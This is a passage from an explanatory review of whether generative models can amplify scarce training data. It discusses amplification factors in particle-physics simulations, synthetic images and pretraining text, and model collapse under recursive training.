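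The generator's error comes only from its estimate of the mean, which is typically off by 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. A small shift of the curve changes the share in the interval by only 0.047 times the shift, because the curve is nearly flat near its peak, so the interval gains almost as much at one end as it loses at the other. The resulting error in the share is about 0.15 percentage points. The physicist would need about 70,000 real samples to get an error that low by counting, so G is about 70.

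This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the 1,000 samples already contained everything needed for the better answer. Counting only uses whether each sample is inside the interval. The generator used all the positions to estimate the mean, then relied on the assumed shape and width of the curve to get the share. A physicist who made the same assumption could have read the share off the fitted curve without generating anything. Bahl and colleagues say that amplification requires additional assumptions.

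Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on the question and the assumption. The first row of the table is the paper's result. The other rows are not in the paper but follow from the same method, again with 1,000 training samples.

| What the generator assumes about the width | True width | Interval | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | About 70 |
| It is 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | About 3.7 |
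| It is 1 | 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | About 0.15 |
| Nothing; it estimates the width too | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | About 9 |
| Nothing; it estimates the width too | 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | About 11 |

Between 0.5 and 1.5 the curve is steep, so an error in the mean matters more and G falls to 3.7, even though the generator has not changed. A single value of G therefore does not describe a generator in general, and we can infer little about rare cases from a high G for common ones.

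If the true width is 1.2, the generator's assumption is wrong. The true share is 16.2%, but the generator's estimate stays at about 19.1% however many samples it produces. Counting only about 150 real samples would give an expected error of the same size, three percentage points, so the company would have used 1,000 samples to get the accuracy of 150.

More training data would not correct this, because the error comes from the assumed width, not the estimated mean. With 10,000 training samples, the output would still be worth about 150, and G would fall to about 0.015. With only 100, G would be about 1.5. A wrong assumption can therefore help when data are very scarce, because its error may be smaller than the random error in so few samples, but it becomes harmful as data accumulate.

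The last two rows show a safer choice, a generator that also estimates the width. It gains much less when the width is 1, but it still works when the width is 1.2. Because it too assumes a bell curve, it would fail if the true curve had two peaks, for example. Someone who doesn't know which assumption is right can't tell whether G is 70 or 0.15 without more real samples.

### A limit for smooth curves

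A bell curve is a strong assumption, and often we know only that the distribution is fairly smooth. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (Watts and Crow, 2024) derives a limit for generated data by treating the distribution as a histogram. If the bars are too narrow, random noise hides the distribution's shape, and if they are too wide, they blur it. As the number of samples N grows, the narrowest reasonable width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the widest shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/∛N.

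A generator cannot show finer detail than its training data, so the width of the bars stays fixed while the number of samples rises. The bars become too wide for the larger dataset once the number of generated samples reaches N to the power of 1.5, where N is the number of training samples. From 1,000 training samples, a generator could produce about 32,000 before the blurring mattered, a 32-fold gain but still well short of the gripper's 100,000. Watts and Crow add that the gain cannot be repeated by training on the generated data, because those data keep the resolution of the original.

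Watts and Crow tested the limit with a very simple generator, which copied 2,000 samples several times and moved each copy at random within its bar. For a bell curve, the copies matched fresh samples well up to the predicted gain of 45, then got steadily worse. For a skewed distribution with a long tail, the match began to worsen at a gain of about 7. When they first took the logarithm of each value, which turns this particular distribution into a bell curve, they could again reach 45. Choosing this transformation required prior knowledge, and it raised the usable gain about sixfold.

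Watts and Crow expect their limit to apply to any generator. But in the example of Bahl and colleagues, a generator turned 1,000 training samples into the equivalent of 70,000, more than twice what the limit allows. The two calculations measure quality differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the example suggests that the limit applies to generators that assume little more than smoothness, and that a generator can exceed it by making a stronger assumption, if that assumption is true.

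### What a limited learner can extract

The data processing inequality uses a definition of information that includes everything someone with unlimited computing power could work out from the data, but real learners have limited computing power. For example, the product of two large primes completely determines them, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them quickly. A dataset that lists the primes next to each product therefore contains no more information, in the theorem's sense, than one that lists only the products, although it would be far more useful to a learner.

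Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the budget into account. For a given dataset and limit on computing time, they look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data. That total is the length of the program plus the extra bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. They call the program's length *epiplexity*. It represents the patterns that a learner with this budget can find, and the extra bits represent what still looks random to it. In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and tracking how much, and for how long, the networks' predictions improve.

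One experiment tested this on three datasets that a computer can generate from very little input. Each example starts with a random row of 64 cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule then updates every cell 48 times, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The model is given the first row and has to predict the last. Models learned to do this almost immediately under one rule and made no progress under another. Under the third, they kept improving with more computing power, because the rows contained complicated but partly predictable patterns.

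The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so generating data by computation does not guarantee that the data contain anything to learn. In the third case, though, the models learned a great deal from data that added nothing in the theorem's sense, since the rule and the first row already determined the last row. Finzi and colleagues give the same explanation for AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess given the rules but no human examples.

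Rearranging existing data can also help. Another experiment presented the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which a model can find by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the second format solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

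This is direct evidence that a learner can get more from the same samples when they are presented differently. But it comes from one game with a large supply of recorded data, and the advantage appeared in only one of two tasks. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since a model may learn patterns that don't help with that task. The measure also depends on the available computing power. In a further test with the third rule, a model with enough computing power could apply the rule step by step and no longer needed the more complicated patterns.

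The gripper company could also present its samples differently. Its recordings may show a cup starting to slide well before it falls. A program that marked this moment in each of the 1,000 trials might help the learner get more from them.

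## Tests of amplification in particle physics and weather

To measure an amplification factor, researchers must know the true distribution or be able to simulate it extensively. They train a generator on a small set of true samples, use it to produce a much larger set, and compare that set with the true distribution. Most of these tests come from particle physics, where slow simulations can supply the true samples.

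### A hundred points from a two-peaked curve

*GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2021) appears to report the first such measurement. The team drew 100 points from a true distribution with two equal bell-shaped peaks. They trained a generator on these points, together with a second network that tried to tell generated points from real ones. The generator's design contained no information about the number or shape of the peaks, but the team adjusted the second network to stop the generator from ignoring one of the peaks, a common failure.

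To score the output, they divided the range into intervals that should each contain the same share of points, such as ten intervals with 10% each. In a set of 100 true points, chance alone makes the share in one of these ten intervals wrong by about 3 percentage points.

Butter and colleagues found that 10,000 generated points were worth between 150 and 500 true ones, depending on the number of intervals. That is 1.5 to 5 times the 100 points used for training, with the highest factor at 50 intervals. For comparison, they fitted the correct formula to the same 100 points, estimating only the position, width and relative height of the two peaks. The fit was worth about 300 true points with ten intervals and almost 1,000 with 50, about twice the generator's result.

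The 10,000 points were worth so few true ones because generated data contain two kinds of error. One comes from chance and shrinks as the number of points grows. The other is the difference between the curve the generator learned and the true curve, and it stays the same however many points the generator produces. If unlimited output is worth 150 true points, this lasting error is about 2.4 percentage points per interval. The figures below are not in the paper but follow from combining the two errors in the usual way, by adding their squares.

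| Points | Typical error in an interval's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 true | 3.0 |
| 100 generated | 3.9 |
| 300 generated | 3.0 |
| 1,000 generated | 2.6 |
| 10,000 generated | 2.5 |
| Unlimited generated | 2.4 |

In this case, it takes about 300 generated points to match the 100 real ones, and points beyond the first 1,000 add almost nothing. The remaining error comes from random fluctuations in the original 100 points, which the network learned during training.

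The team then tried distributions with more dimensions. With 100 training points again, now scattered around a ring, the factor was about 4 for distance from the centre but below 2 for the angle. The improvement was greatest where the points were dense, as one would expect if the generator was filling gaps between neighbours.

In a five-dimensional test, Butter and colleagues used 500 training points and found an amplification factor close to 4 when they divided the space into 243 cells. With 7,776 cells the factor rose to about 25, but this took more than 100,000 generated points. The factor was so high partly because the alternative was to estimate each cell's contents by counting training points, which works very badly when about 94% of the cells contain none. Butter and colleagues note that real collision simulations also have large regions where physicists expect less than one event,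 so the comparison is not artificial.

### The objection that a network knows no physics

Many physicists doubted that this was possible, since the network has no information about physics beyond its training data. Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020) stated the objection as a theorem in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*: adding generated collisions to the simulated ones does not make it easier to tell competing physical theories apart, as the data processing inequality would suggest. This holds even if training goes perfectly, and for both common and rare collisions.

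They compare the generator to software that sharpens a grainy security-camera picture. The software can make the face clearer if the picture already contains enough to identify the person. But if the picture fits two people equally well, someone could write software that shows either of them.

The theorem assumes that the generator replaces the entire simulation and that physicists can analyse the data by any method, including the best possible one. The second assumption explains how a generator could still turn 100 points into the equivalent of 500. As in the earlier bell-curve example, Butter and colleagues judged the real points only by counting them in intervals, while the generator and the fitted formula used more of the information in the points.

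*Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review by Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), answers the objection by pointing out that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they also add an assumption, though a weaker one than a fitted formula does. If the true distribution is smooth, this tendency moves the generator's output closer to it.

The review also acknowledges that physicists might not need generators at all if they had a perfect method of analysis. They don't have one, so a large set of generated collisions is a practical way to build the smoothness assumption into analyses based on counting.

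There are good reasons to accept this assumption for simulated collisions. The theory implies that the distribution has no features finer than the peaks caused by short-lived particles, and physicists know how wide those peaks are. Diefenbacher and colleagues advise against amplifying real measurements, because these probably contain features that nobody knows about. A generator might smooth over a small unexpected peak that could be a discovery.

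### How well the proposed limit fits the measurements

Watts and Crow's limit for smooth curves is N to the power of 1.5 generated points from N training points, and they compared it with published results. Butter and colleagues trained their generator on 100 points, which gives a limit of 1,000, and with ten intervals its error leveled off at about that number. Another team trained a generator on 1,000 simulated particle showers in a detector and found its output comparable to as many as 50,000 fully simulated showers. The limit for 1,000 showers is about 32,000, and Watts and Crow treat the result as lying at its upper edge.

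The comparison used only results with ten intervals, and finer divisions fit less well. For 500 training points, the limit is about 11,000 generated points, but the five-dimensional generator needed more than 100,000 to reach its amplification factor of 25. The limit is also on how many points are worth generating, which can be much higher than the number of true points they replace.

Watts and Crow also tested their claim that the gain cannot be repeated. They enlarged 500 points to 2,000, then used those as training data for a second round. The match with the truth began to worsen at a total of about 11,000 points, which is the limit for 500 true points. The limit for 2,000 true points would have been about 90,000. The intermediate step therefore gained nothing, which counts against plans to bootstrap in several rounds without new samples.

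### Top-quark pairs

A two-peaked curve is much simpler than a real collision. Bahl and colleagues therefore tested some of the best available generators on simulated collisions that produce a top quark and its antiparticle. They trained the generators on about 500,000 collisions and compared the output with 8 million others. One generator was an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The other two, L-GATr and LLoCa, had a built-in assumption from special relativity that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant speeds.

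The strictest test used a classifier trained to spot any difference between generated and true collisions. Over the whole range of collisions, all three generators failed it badly. The paper's table gives amplification factors of 0.0004 for the ordinary transformer, 0.01 for L-GATr and 0.03 for LLoCa. Unlimited output from the best generator was worth about 15,000 true collisions, though it had trained on 500,000. The paper's text gives higher values, about 0.01 for the ordinary transformer and 0.1 for the other two, still far below 1.

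The results were better for rare collisions in which the two top quarks have a very high combined mass. About one collision in 1,250 falls in the range examined, or about 400 of the training collisions. In this range, LLoCa reached a factor of 1.7, L-GATr 0.9 and the ordinary transformer 0.06. A less demanding test, based only on the number of collisions in this range, also gave LLoCa a factor slightly above 1 and the ordinary transformer a factor below 1.

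The generator did better where it had fewer examples, which fits the earlier bell-curve example, in which a flawed generator helped only when data were scarce. A count of 400 collisions has a random error of about 5%, so a generator can have a noticeable flaw and still do better than the count.

But a generator does not always help when training samples are scarce. When the team trained one on 1,000 points around a ring, its amplification factor at the outer edge was below 1 in two dimensions and close to 0 in four. The factor again depended on the measure used: with the edges excluded, the two-dimensional generator had a factor of 3.8 for the distance from the centre, but only 0.04 when the team used a classifier to look for any difference at all. The generator would therefore have helped a physicist who needed only the distance, but anyone who needed every detail would have been much better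 off with the original 1,000 points.

For collisions that produce four additional jets (sprays of particles), Bahl and colleagues estimated amplification factors of roughly 5 to 10 in the same high-mass range. They had no large test set for these collisions, so they relied partly on how much ten separately trained networks disagreed. This method can overestimate the factor. For the four-dimensional ring, it gave 2.8 when the true value was 1.3.

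### Learning an amplitude instead of a distribution

In *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) report much larger amplification factors from a different approach. They studied collisions that produce a Z boson, a heavy particle, with one to four gluons. For every possible outcome, the theory gives a number called the squared amplitude. This number determines how likely the outcome is when multiplied by other quantities that are known and quick to compute. Calculating the squared amplitude can be slow, so the team trained a surrogate for this step and left the rest of the simulation unchanged.

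They trained surrogates on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million exact values, then tested them in the sparse tails where the Z boson leaves the collision with very high sideways momentum. The table gives the results for the surrogates trained on 1 million values, the only ones with any training points in these tails. The "share" columns show how well the surrogate predicted the fraction of collisions in each tail. The "detail" columns show how well it predicted the distribution of collisions within the tail, which is a stricter test.

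| Produced with the Z | Sideways momentum, GeV | Training points in the tail | Share: worth in true points | Share: factor | Detail: worth in true points | Detail: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gluon | 700–800 | 3 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,670 |
| 2 gluons | 900–1,000 | 4 | 660,000 | 165,000 | 110 | 28 |
| 3 gluons | 1,100–1,200 | 7 | 550,000 | 79,000 | Unclear | 290 |
| 4 gluons | 1,200–1,400 | 7 | 560,000 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 290 |

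These factors are very large partly because they are calculated by dividing by the small number of training points in the tail. Where there were three such points, a repeat of the experiment could easily have produced one or six by chance, which would change the factor severalfold. Some of the published figures also conflict. For three gluons, the stated factor doesn't match the numbers in the detailed comparison. For four gluons, the text reports 12 training points in the tail rather than seven, which would lower the factors to about 47,000 and 170.

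The surrogate learned the tail from a million values across the whole range, not just the three points in the tail, and applied the same function everywhere. A physicist who cares about one tail could instead run the exact calculation there, as the team did to obtain its test sets, each with a million points in the tail. That was practical for these processes, but Bahl, Plehn and Revelli have in mind more elaborate calculations, in which each exact value takes much more computation.

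Surrogates with no training points in the tail provide the more convincing evidence. With one gluon, the surrogate trained on 10,000 values had reliable coverage only up to about 200 GeV. Its predictions stayed close to the exact calculation up to about 1,000 GeV, though they were less accurate than those of surrogates trained on more values. For this process, 100,000 values were about as good as a million, but with four gluons, accuracy was still improving at a million.

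Bahl, Plehn and Revelli attribute their surrogate's advantage over the top-quark generators to its smaller task. A generator of whole collisions has to learn the amplitude, the range of possible outcomes, the make-up of the colliding protons and the effects of the selection rules together, and its accuracy depends on whichever is hardest to learn. The surrogate learns one smooth function, and people supply the rest as equations. Their network, L-GATr, also has the symmetry of special relativity built in.

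A surrogate's training data are also more informative than a generator's. A generator is given only the locations of points and has to infer from their spacing how likely each region is, so chance affects everything it learns. A surrogate is given the exact value at every point. In a region with three points, a generator has little more than the count to learn from, while a surrogate has three exact values and can estimate the rest from nearby points because the function is smooth.

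The gripper company could divide its task in a similar way. If it already had equations for the arm's motion, it could use the 1,000 trials to train a model of only the grip between rubber and object. But each trial would still show only whether the object was held or dropped, unless the company also measured the forces.

### What physicists cannot yet predict

Physicists can measure amplification after the fact, but they cannot predict it well. Diefenbacher and colleagues write that it is still unclear what exactly determines a generator's amplification factor or how to raise it. A poor result may mean that the training set was too small or that the network was too simple for the distribution. More data would help only in the first case, and nobody has yet investigated how to tell the two apart. Amplification is also unexplored for generators that produce samples for specified conditions,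 which the gripper company would need if it wanted more trials with wet glasses.

Checking the amplification factor also raises the circular testing problem again. Comparing several networks avoids the need for a large set of true samples, but it misses any mistake they all share, such as one caused by their common design. The review leaves open whether anyone can tell, before using a generator, when its errors will outweigh the gain.

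### Events missing from the training data

The one-gluon surrogate did well far outside its training range, but in that case the smooth function it had learned continued into the tail. According to the review, a network cannot learn a distinctive feature that its training data do not show. Its accuracy on extreme events therefore depends heavily on whether they are a continuation of ordinary ones or something new, and the data alone may not be enough to tell.

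AI weather models learn from records of past weather, and a future storm may be stronger than any in those records. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined "gray swan" cyclones, which are physically possible but so rare that the training data may not contain one. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), this study and others found substantial shortcomings in forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather, raising the concern that AI models succeed mainly in conditions their training data represent well. Another study, cited in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), gives its conclusion in its title, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Numerical models compute the weather from physical equations, so they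 do not need records of a similar storm.

More recent results are better for AI. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three leading models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecast, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the world as a whole. AI models can therefore forecast severe weather well. But a severe cyclone can still resemble those in the training data, so the result does not show that the models could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

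A learned model can sometimes be more accurate than its training data, as the thesis on physical equations mentioned earlier found for surrogates. Diefenbacher and colleagues consider this closely related to amplification and attribute both to the network's preference for smooth functions.

If that explanation is right, the advantage depends on the kind of error in the training data. Errors that vary irregularly between examples tend to cancel when a network fits a smooth function to the data. An error that appears in every example, such as the absence of small eddies from a coarse turbine simulation, does not cancel, so the network will learn it as if it were correct.

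## Training image and language models on unchecked generated data

Particle physicists could score a generator because they had a large supply of true collisions to compare it with. Nobody can compute the true distribution of photographs or web pages, so researchers train a model on generated pictures or text and test it on real data. In the experiments below, nobody checks whether the generated pictures or sentences are correct.

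### Generated pictures and the generator's own training set

Some models trained on generated images have outperformed models trained on real ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into images. This model outperformed a similar one trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images. The result is puzzling because Stable Diffusion was itself trained on LAION-2B, so by the data processing inequality its images could not contain more information than that collection.

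Geng and colleagues point out that the images being compared differed in subject matter as well as in whether they were real or generated. The generated images showed exactly the categories in the test, such as types of flower, while LAION-2B covered a wide range of subjects. To give real images the same advantage, the team searched LAION-2B for images of the test categories and trained on those.

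This *retrieval baseline* tests the circular argument directly. Both sets of images come from the same collection, one from a generator trained on it and the other from a search of it. If the generator adds something useful, such as a good built-in assumption, its images should be better for training than the ones it learned from.

Geng and colleagues further trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on either generated or retrieved images. They then fitted a simple classifier to its output using labelled photographs from each test. Without this extra training of CLIP, the classifier identified 64.9% of aircraft types correctly. Training on 139,000 generated images raised the figure to 68.7%, and training on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%.

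Generated images did not beat retrieved ones in any of the five tests. In three tests, training on generated images made CLIP worse at choosing the right category name without the extra classifier. An automatic filter had already removed the 70% of images in each set that matched their labels least well, so a lack of filtering does not explain these results.

A generator can produce more pictures than a search can find, but this helped only a little. With 500,000 generated aircraft pictures, CLIP did about as well as with 15,000 real ones. If we count only the 139,000 aircraft images that the search found, the amplification factor is about 0.1. It might rise with more pictures, since accuracy was still improving at 500,000. In a test on textures, however, accuracy fell once the set exceeded 110,000 generated pictures. Adding generated aircraft pictures to the full set of real ones also gave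 worse results than using the real ones alone.

Part of the reason is that generated pictures get details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the engines or wheels incorrectly, so a model trained on these pictures learns from false examples. Blur and other artifacts also did harm. When the team used Stable Diffusion to add artifacts to real photographs while keeping the aircraft intact, accuracy fell, though not as far as with fully generated pictures.

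CLIP had already trained on LAION-2B, so its gain of almost 18 percentage points came from training again on the relevant part of that data. A company with a large, mixed collection should therefore search it before building a generator. The gripper company has no such collection, and Geng and colleagues say that synthetic data remain useful when the original images are private or otherwise unavailable.

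They also mention an earlier study in which generated medical images outperformed retrieved ones. That generator had received extra training on real medical images, so it had information that the search could not find.

Better-looking generated pictures are not necessarily better training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues used thirteen image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to produce pictures in 200 categories. They trained classifiers on those pictures alone and tested the classifiers on real photographs. Accuracy tended to be lower with newer generators, even though these produced more realistic pictures and followed instructions better. The newer generators' output had narrowed to a polished style that left out much of the variety in real photographs.

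More detailed instructions improved the results, but a language model wrote them by describing the real training photographs, which someone short of photographs would not have. Adamkiewicz and colleagues do cite several studies in which classifiers trained only on generated pictures matched or came close to those trained on real ones. Those studies mostly used earlier generators, and the circular argument would require generated pictures to do more than match real ones.

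### New documents from old ones

The evidence that a system can benefit from its own data is stronger for text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with 3 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. They limited it to a fixed amount of real text, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

The method first finds pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. A model already trained on the same text then learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Next, this model receives documents from the collection and writes a new related document for each. A new model then trains from scratch on the real and generated documents together.

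Yang and colleagues compared the resulting model with two others. One trained only on the real text, repeated 20 times. The other, which they call the oracle, had access to far more real text. All three trained on the same number of tokens, though finding the pairs and writing the new documents took extra computing. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six sets of questions.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
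|---|---|---|
| Real text available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Tokens seen during training | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Generated tokens among them | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Accuracy with repeated real text | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy with generated documents added | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy with more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Share of the oracle's gain recovered | 42% | 48% |

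In the smaller experiment, the oracle had 20 times as much real text. If accuracy rose by the same amount with each doubling of the text, 42% of the oracle's gain would correspond to about 35 billion tokens, or an amplification factor of 3.5. The true factor is probably lower, because Yang and colleagues cite evidence that repeating text up to four times does almost no harm. If so, 50 billion tokens repeated four times might have matched the oracle, and the generated documents would have made 10 billion tokens as useful as about 20 billion, a factor of 2.

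The larger experiment is harder to interpret. There wasn't enough text for a full comparison, so the oracle had only about ten times as much as the other models. The differences were also small, and the generated documents helped more than the additional real text on two of the six question sets, which suggests that chance affected the scores. On two of the three tests of how well the models predicted unseen text, the generated documents recovered only about a sixth of the oracle's gain.

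Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weakness in how language models learn. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Ordinary training also treats each document separately, so it misses much of what related documents have in common. The generated documents state some of these connections explicitly. This agrees with the chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, in which a model learned more from the same games when they were presented differently.

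The generated documents also contained false statements. One source document, a guide to San Diego coffee houses, described the baristas at Café Lestat as average. A document generated from it called the café a "stand-out" and its baristas "amazing". An automated check found factual errors in 15% of generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

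The generator made more errors when it had less real text. Yang and colleagues say that the method cannot be scaled down, because a generator trained on too little text may not write coherently. Even their smaller experiment began with 12 million documents, so we can learn little from it about a gripper company with 1,000 trials.

The system also used a small ready-made model from another developer to decide which documents were related. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, accurately describes it as self-improvement without copying from any ready-made model that follows instructions. Yang and colleagues think the learner's own internal representations could replace the outside model, since the task only requires a rough judgement of relevance, but they did not test that at this scale.

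### Learning from a better-read teacher

In many reported successes with synthetic data, the generator was trained on much more data than the model learning from it. The blogger dblalock gives the example of GPT-4 writing exercises for a weaker model, which improves because the exercises carry information from GPT-4's better training data. This is *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. It can be very useful, but it does not help when the teacher would first need to be trained on the missing samples.

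Rephrased text is a common in-between case. An existing language model rewrites web pages, perhaps as clear explanations or questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the page, but the model learned how to express them from far more text than the page contains.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures of data. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, however, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary text alone. The real text therefore still mattered, even though the generator had presumably improved the wording.

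If the teacher's knowledge explained most of this gain, a more capable teacher should produce better data. The same study found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a commercial system for rephrasing web text, similarly reports that a rephrasing model's quality does not predict the quality of its data. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the new wording itself helps. Even a fairly small ready-made model has usually learned from far more text than the pages it is given, so its knowledge could still explain some of the gain.

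To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the rephrasing model on the learner's own data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) argues that such a model should also help, given enough computing power. But in its main experiments, the learner received 200 million tokens of web text, and a ready-made model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the rest of its training data.

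In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test that kept the amount of text the same. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, then trained a second model of the same design to learn from the first. The second model made smaller prediction errors than the first, although neither had access to other data. They also trained eight such models, averaged their predictions and distilled the result into one model of the original size, which kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

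The same study gives a reason to be cautious about such gains, because it suggests that a larger saving is possible without generated text. When a model repeats a small dataset many times, it starts memorising accidental details. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting of a standard safeguard against this was up to 30 times stronger than usual. They estimate that combining the safeguard with larger models and averaging could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data, if computing power were unlimited. That is a saving of about a factor of five, compared with roughly 2 to 3.5 for generated documents. The result supports the reply to Hartmann that better algorithms could reduce the number of samples required.

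A better-tuned comparison might also have reduced the gain reported by Yang and colleagues, who used the same training settings for every model. In image recognition, *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) showed that some published student models had beaten their teachers only because the teachers were poorly tuned. With better settings, the teachers outperformed those students. Self-distillation still gave a small benefit, in one case raising accuracy from 97.16% to 97.40%.

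Dblalock calls small gains of this kind regularisation, the machine-learning term for a helpful bias like the one in the earlier mug example. For instance, adding slightly noisy copies of each data point to a simple statistical model's training data has the same effect as pulling the model's estimates towards zero.

### Model collapse

So far, each generator has produced training data only once. If generated data is useful, developers could train a new generator on it and repeat the process. A bell curve shows how this repetition can go wrong.

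Suppose a company takes 100 measurements from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first generator estimates the mean and variance from these measurements and produces 100 new ones. The second generator learns only from those, and so on. If each generator calculates the variance by dividing by the number of samples, n, the expected variance after t rounds is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

The variance shrinks because a generator has to measure the spread around its samples' own average, which is at least as close to the samples, taken together, as the true mean is. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. That figure is an average over many repetitions, and in half of them the variance would have fallen below about 13% of the original.

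Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would keep the expected variance at 1, but the variance in a typical sequence would still shrink to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. The average stays at 1 only because a few sequences end up with very large variances.

The mean also drifts, so the generated samples cluster more and more tightly around an increasingly wrong value. After 100 rounds of the original procedure, the mean would typically be about 0.8 away from the true value.

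Rare values disappear fastest. Originally, about one measurement in 22 was more than two units from the centre of the curve. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1,000 is. When the data consists of separate categories, a rare category can disappear immediately and permanently. If the gripper company's trials happen to include no wet glass, a generator that only reproduces the kinds of object it has seen will never produce any. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case, "total collapse", as a language model that ends up producing only a single token.

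Larger batches would reduce the loss of variance. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected variance would fall by only 1% over 100 rounds. Since generated samples are easy to produce, the company could instead start with 100 and double the number each round, which would limit the total expected loss to about 2%. But larger batches would only preserve the first generator's estimate, including its errors.

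Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes experiments of this kind on mixtures of bell curves, image generators called autoencoders, and language models, with each new model trained only on its predecessor's output. According to dblalock, an earlier version of the work showed in theory and in practice that the models lost the rarest parts of the distribution.

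Other researchers have since found similar damage elsewhere. According to the summary in *SynthSentry* (2026), images get visibly worse, models that write code get worse at it, and language models can stay fluent while making more factual errors. Those errors are especially hard to notice if nobody checks the text.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers would not normally throw away their real data after each round. They tested both replacing the old data and *accumulating* it, which means keeping the real samples and every later batch. In a simple model that fits a line to data, the error kept growing when they replaced the data but soon levelled off when they accumulated it.

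The bell curve shows why, if we assume that its width is known and only the mean has to be estimated. When each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new random error of the same typical size. Because random errors partly cancel, the total after 100 rounds is about ten times the first one. When the batches accumulate, the second makes up half of the data, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each has less influence than the one before. In terms of variance, the total is

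1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the variance of the first estimate. The typical error therefore never grows by more than about 28%, however many rounds follow.

However, the error never falls below that of the first estimate either. In this example, keeping the real data limits the damage from the generated data but does not make the generated data useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly reports that accumulating generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

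The gripper company can easily avoid this danger because it knows which 1,000 trials are real and can keep them. Developers who collect text from the web find this harder because they often cannot tell whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that repeated training on generated data does not always lead to collapse, but still disagreed about what prevents it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that replacing earlier data can have sharply different effects from accumulating it, and that even accumulation is safe only under certain mathematical conditions. The outcome also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the training set grows.

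*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists some settings in which a little generated data did significant harm, others in which researchers reduced or avoided the damage, and a few in which the generated data helped.

Some of these differences come from the generators themselves. The bell-curve generator uses the right shape, so its only errors come from the limited number of samples. Diffusion models, which are behind most current image programs, also make errors in how they learn and produce each picture. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* shows that one such error is enough to make the output drift further from the truth each round, so larger batches would not prevent the drift.

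A small supply of fresh data may not prevent collapse either. In one experiment from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), 10% of each round's training set consisted of new samples from the true distribution, but the output kept spreading further from it. Researchers call both this spreading and the shrinking bell curve "collapse", although they are opposites.

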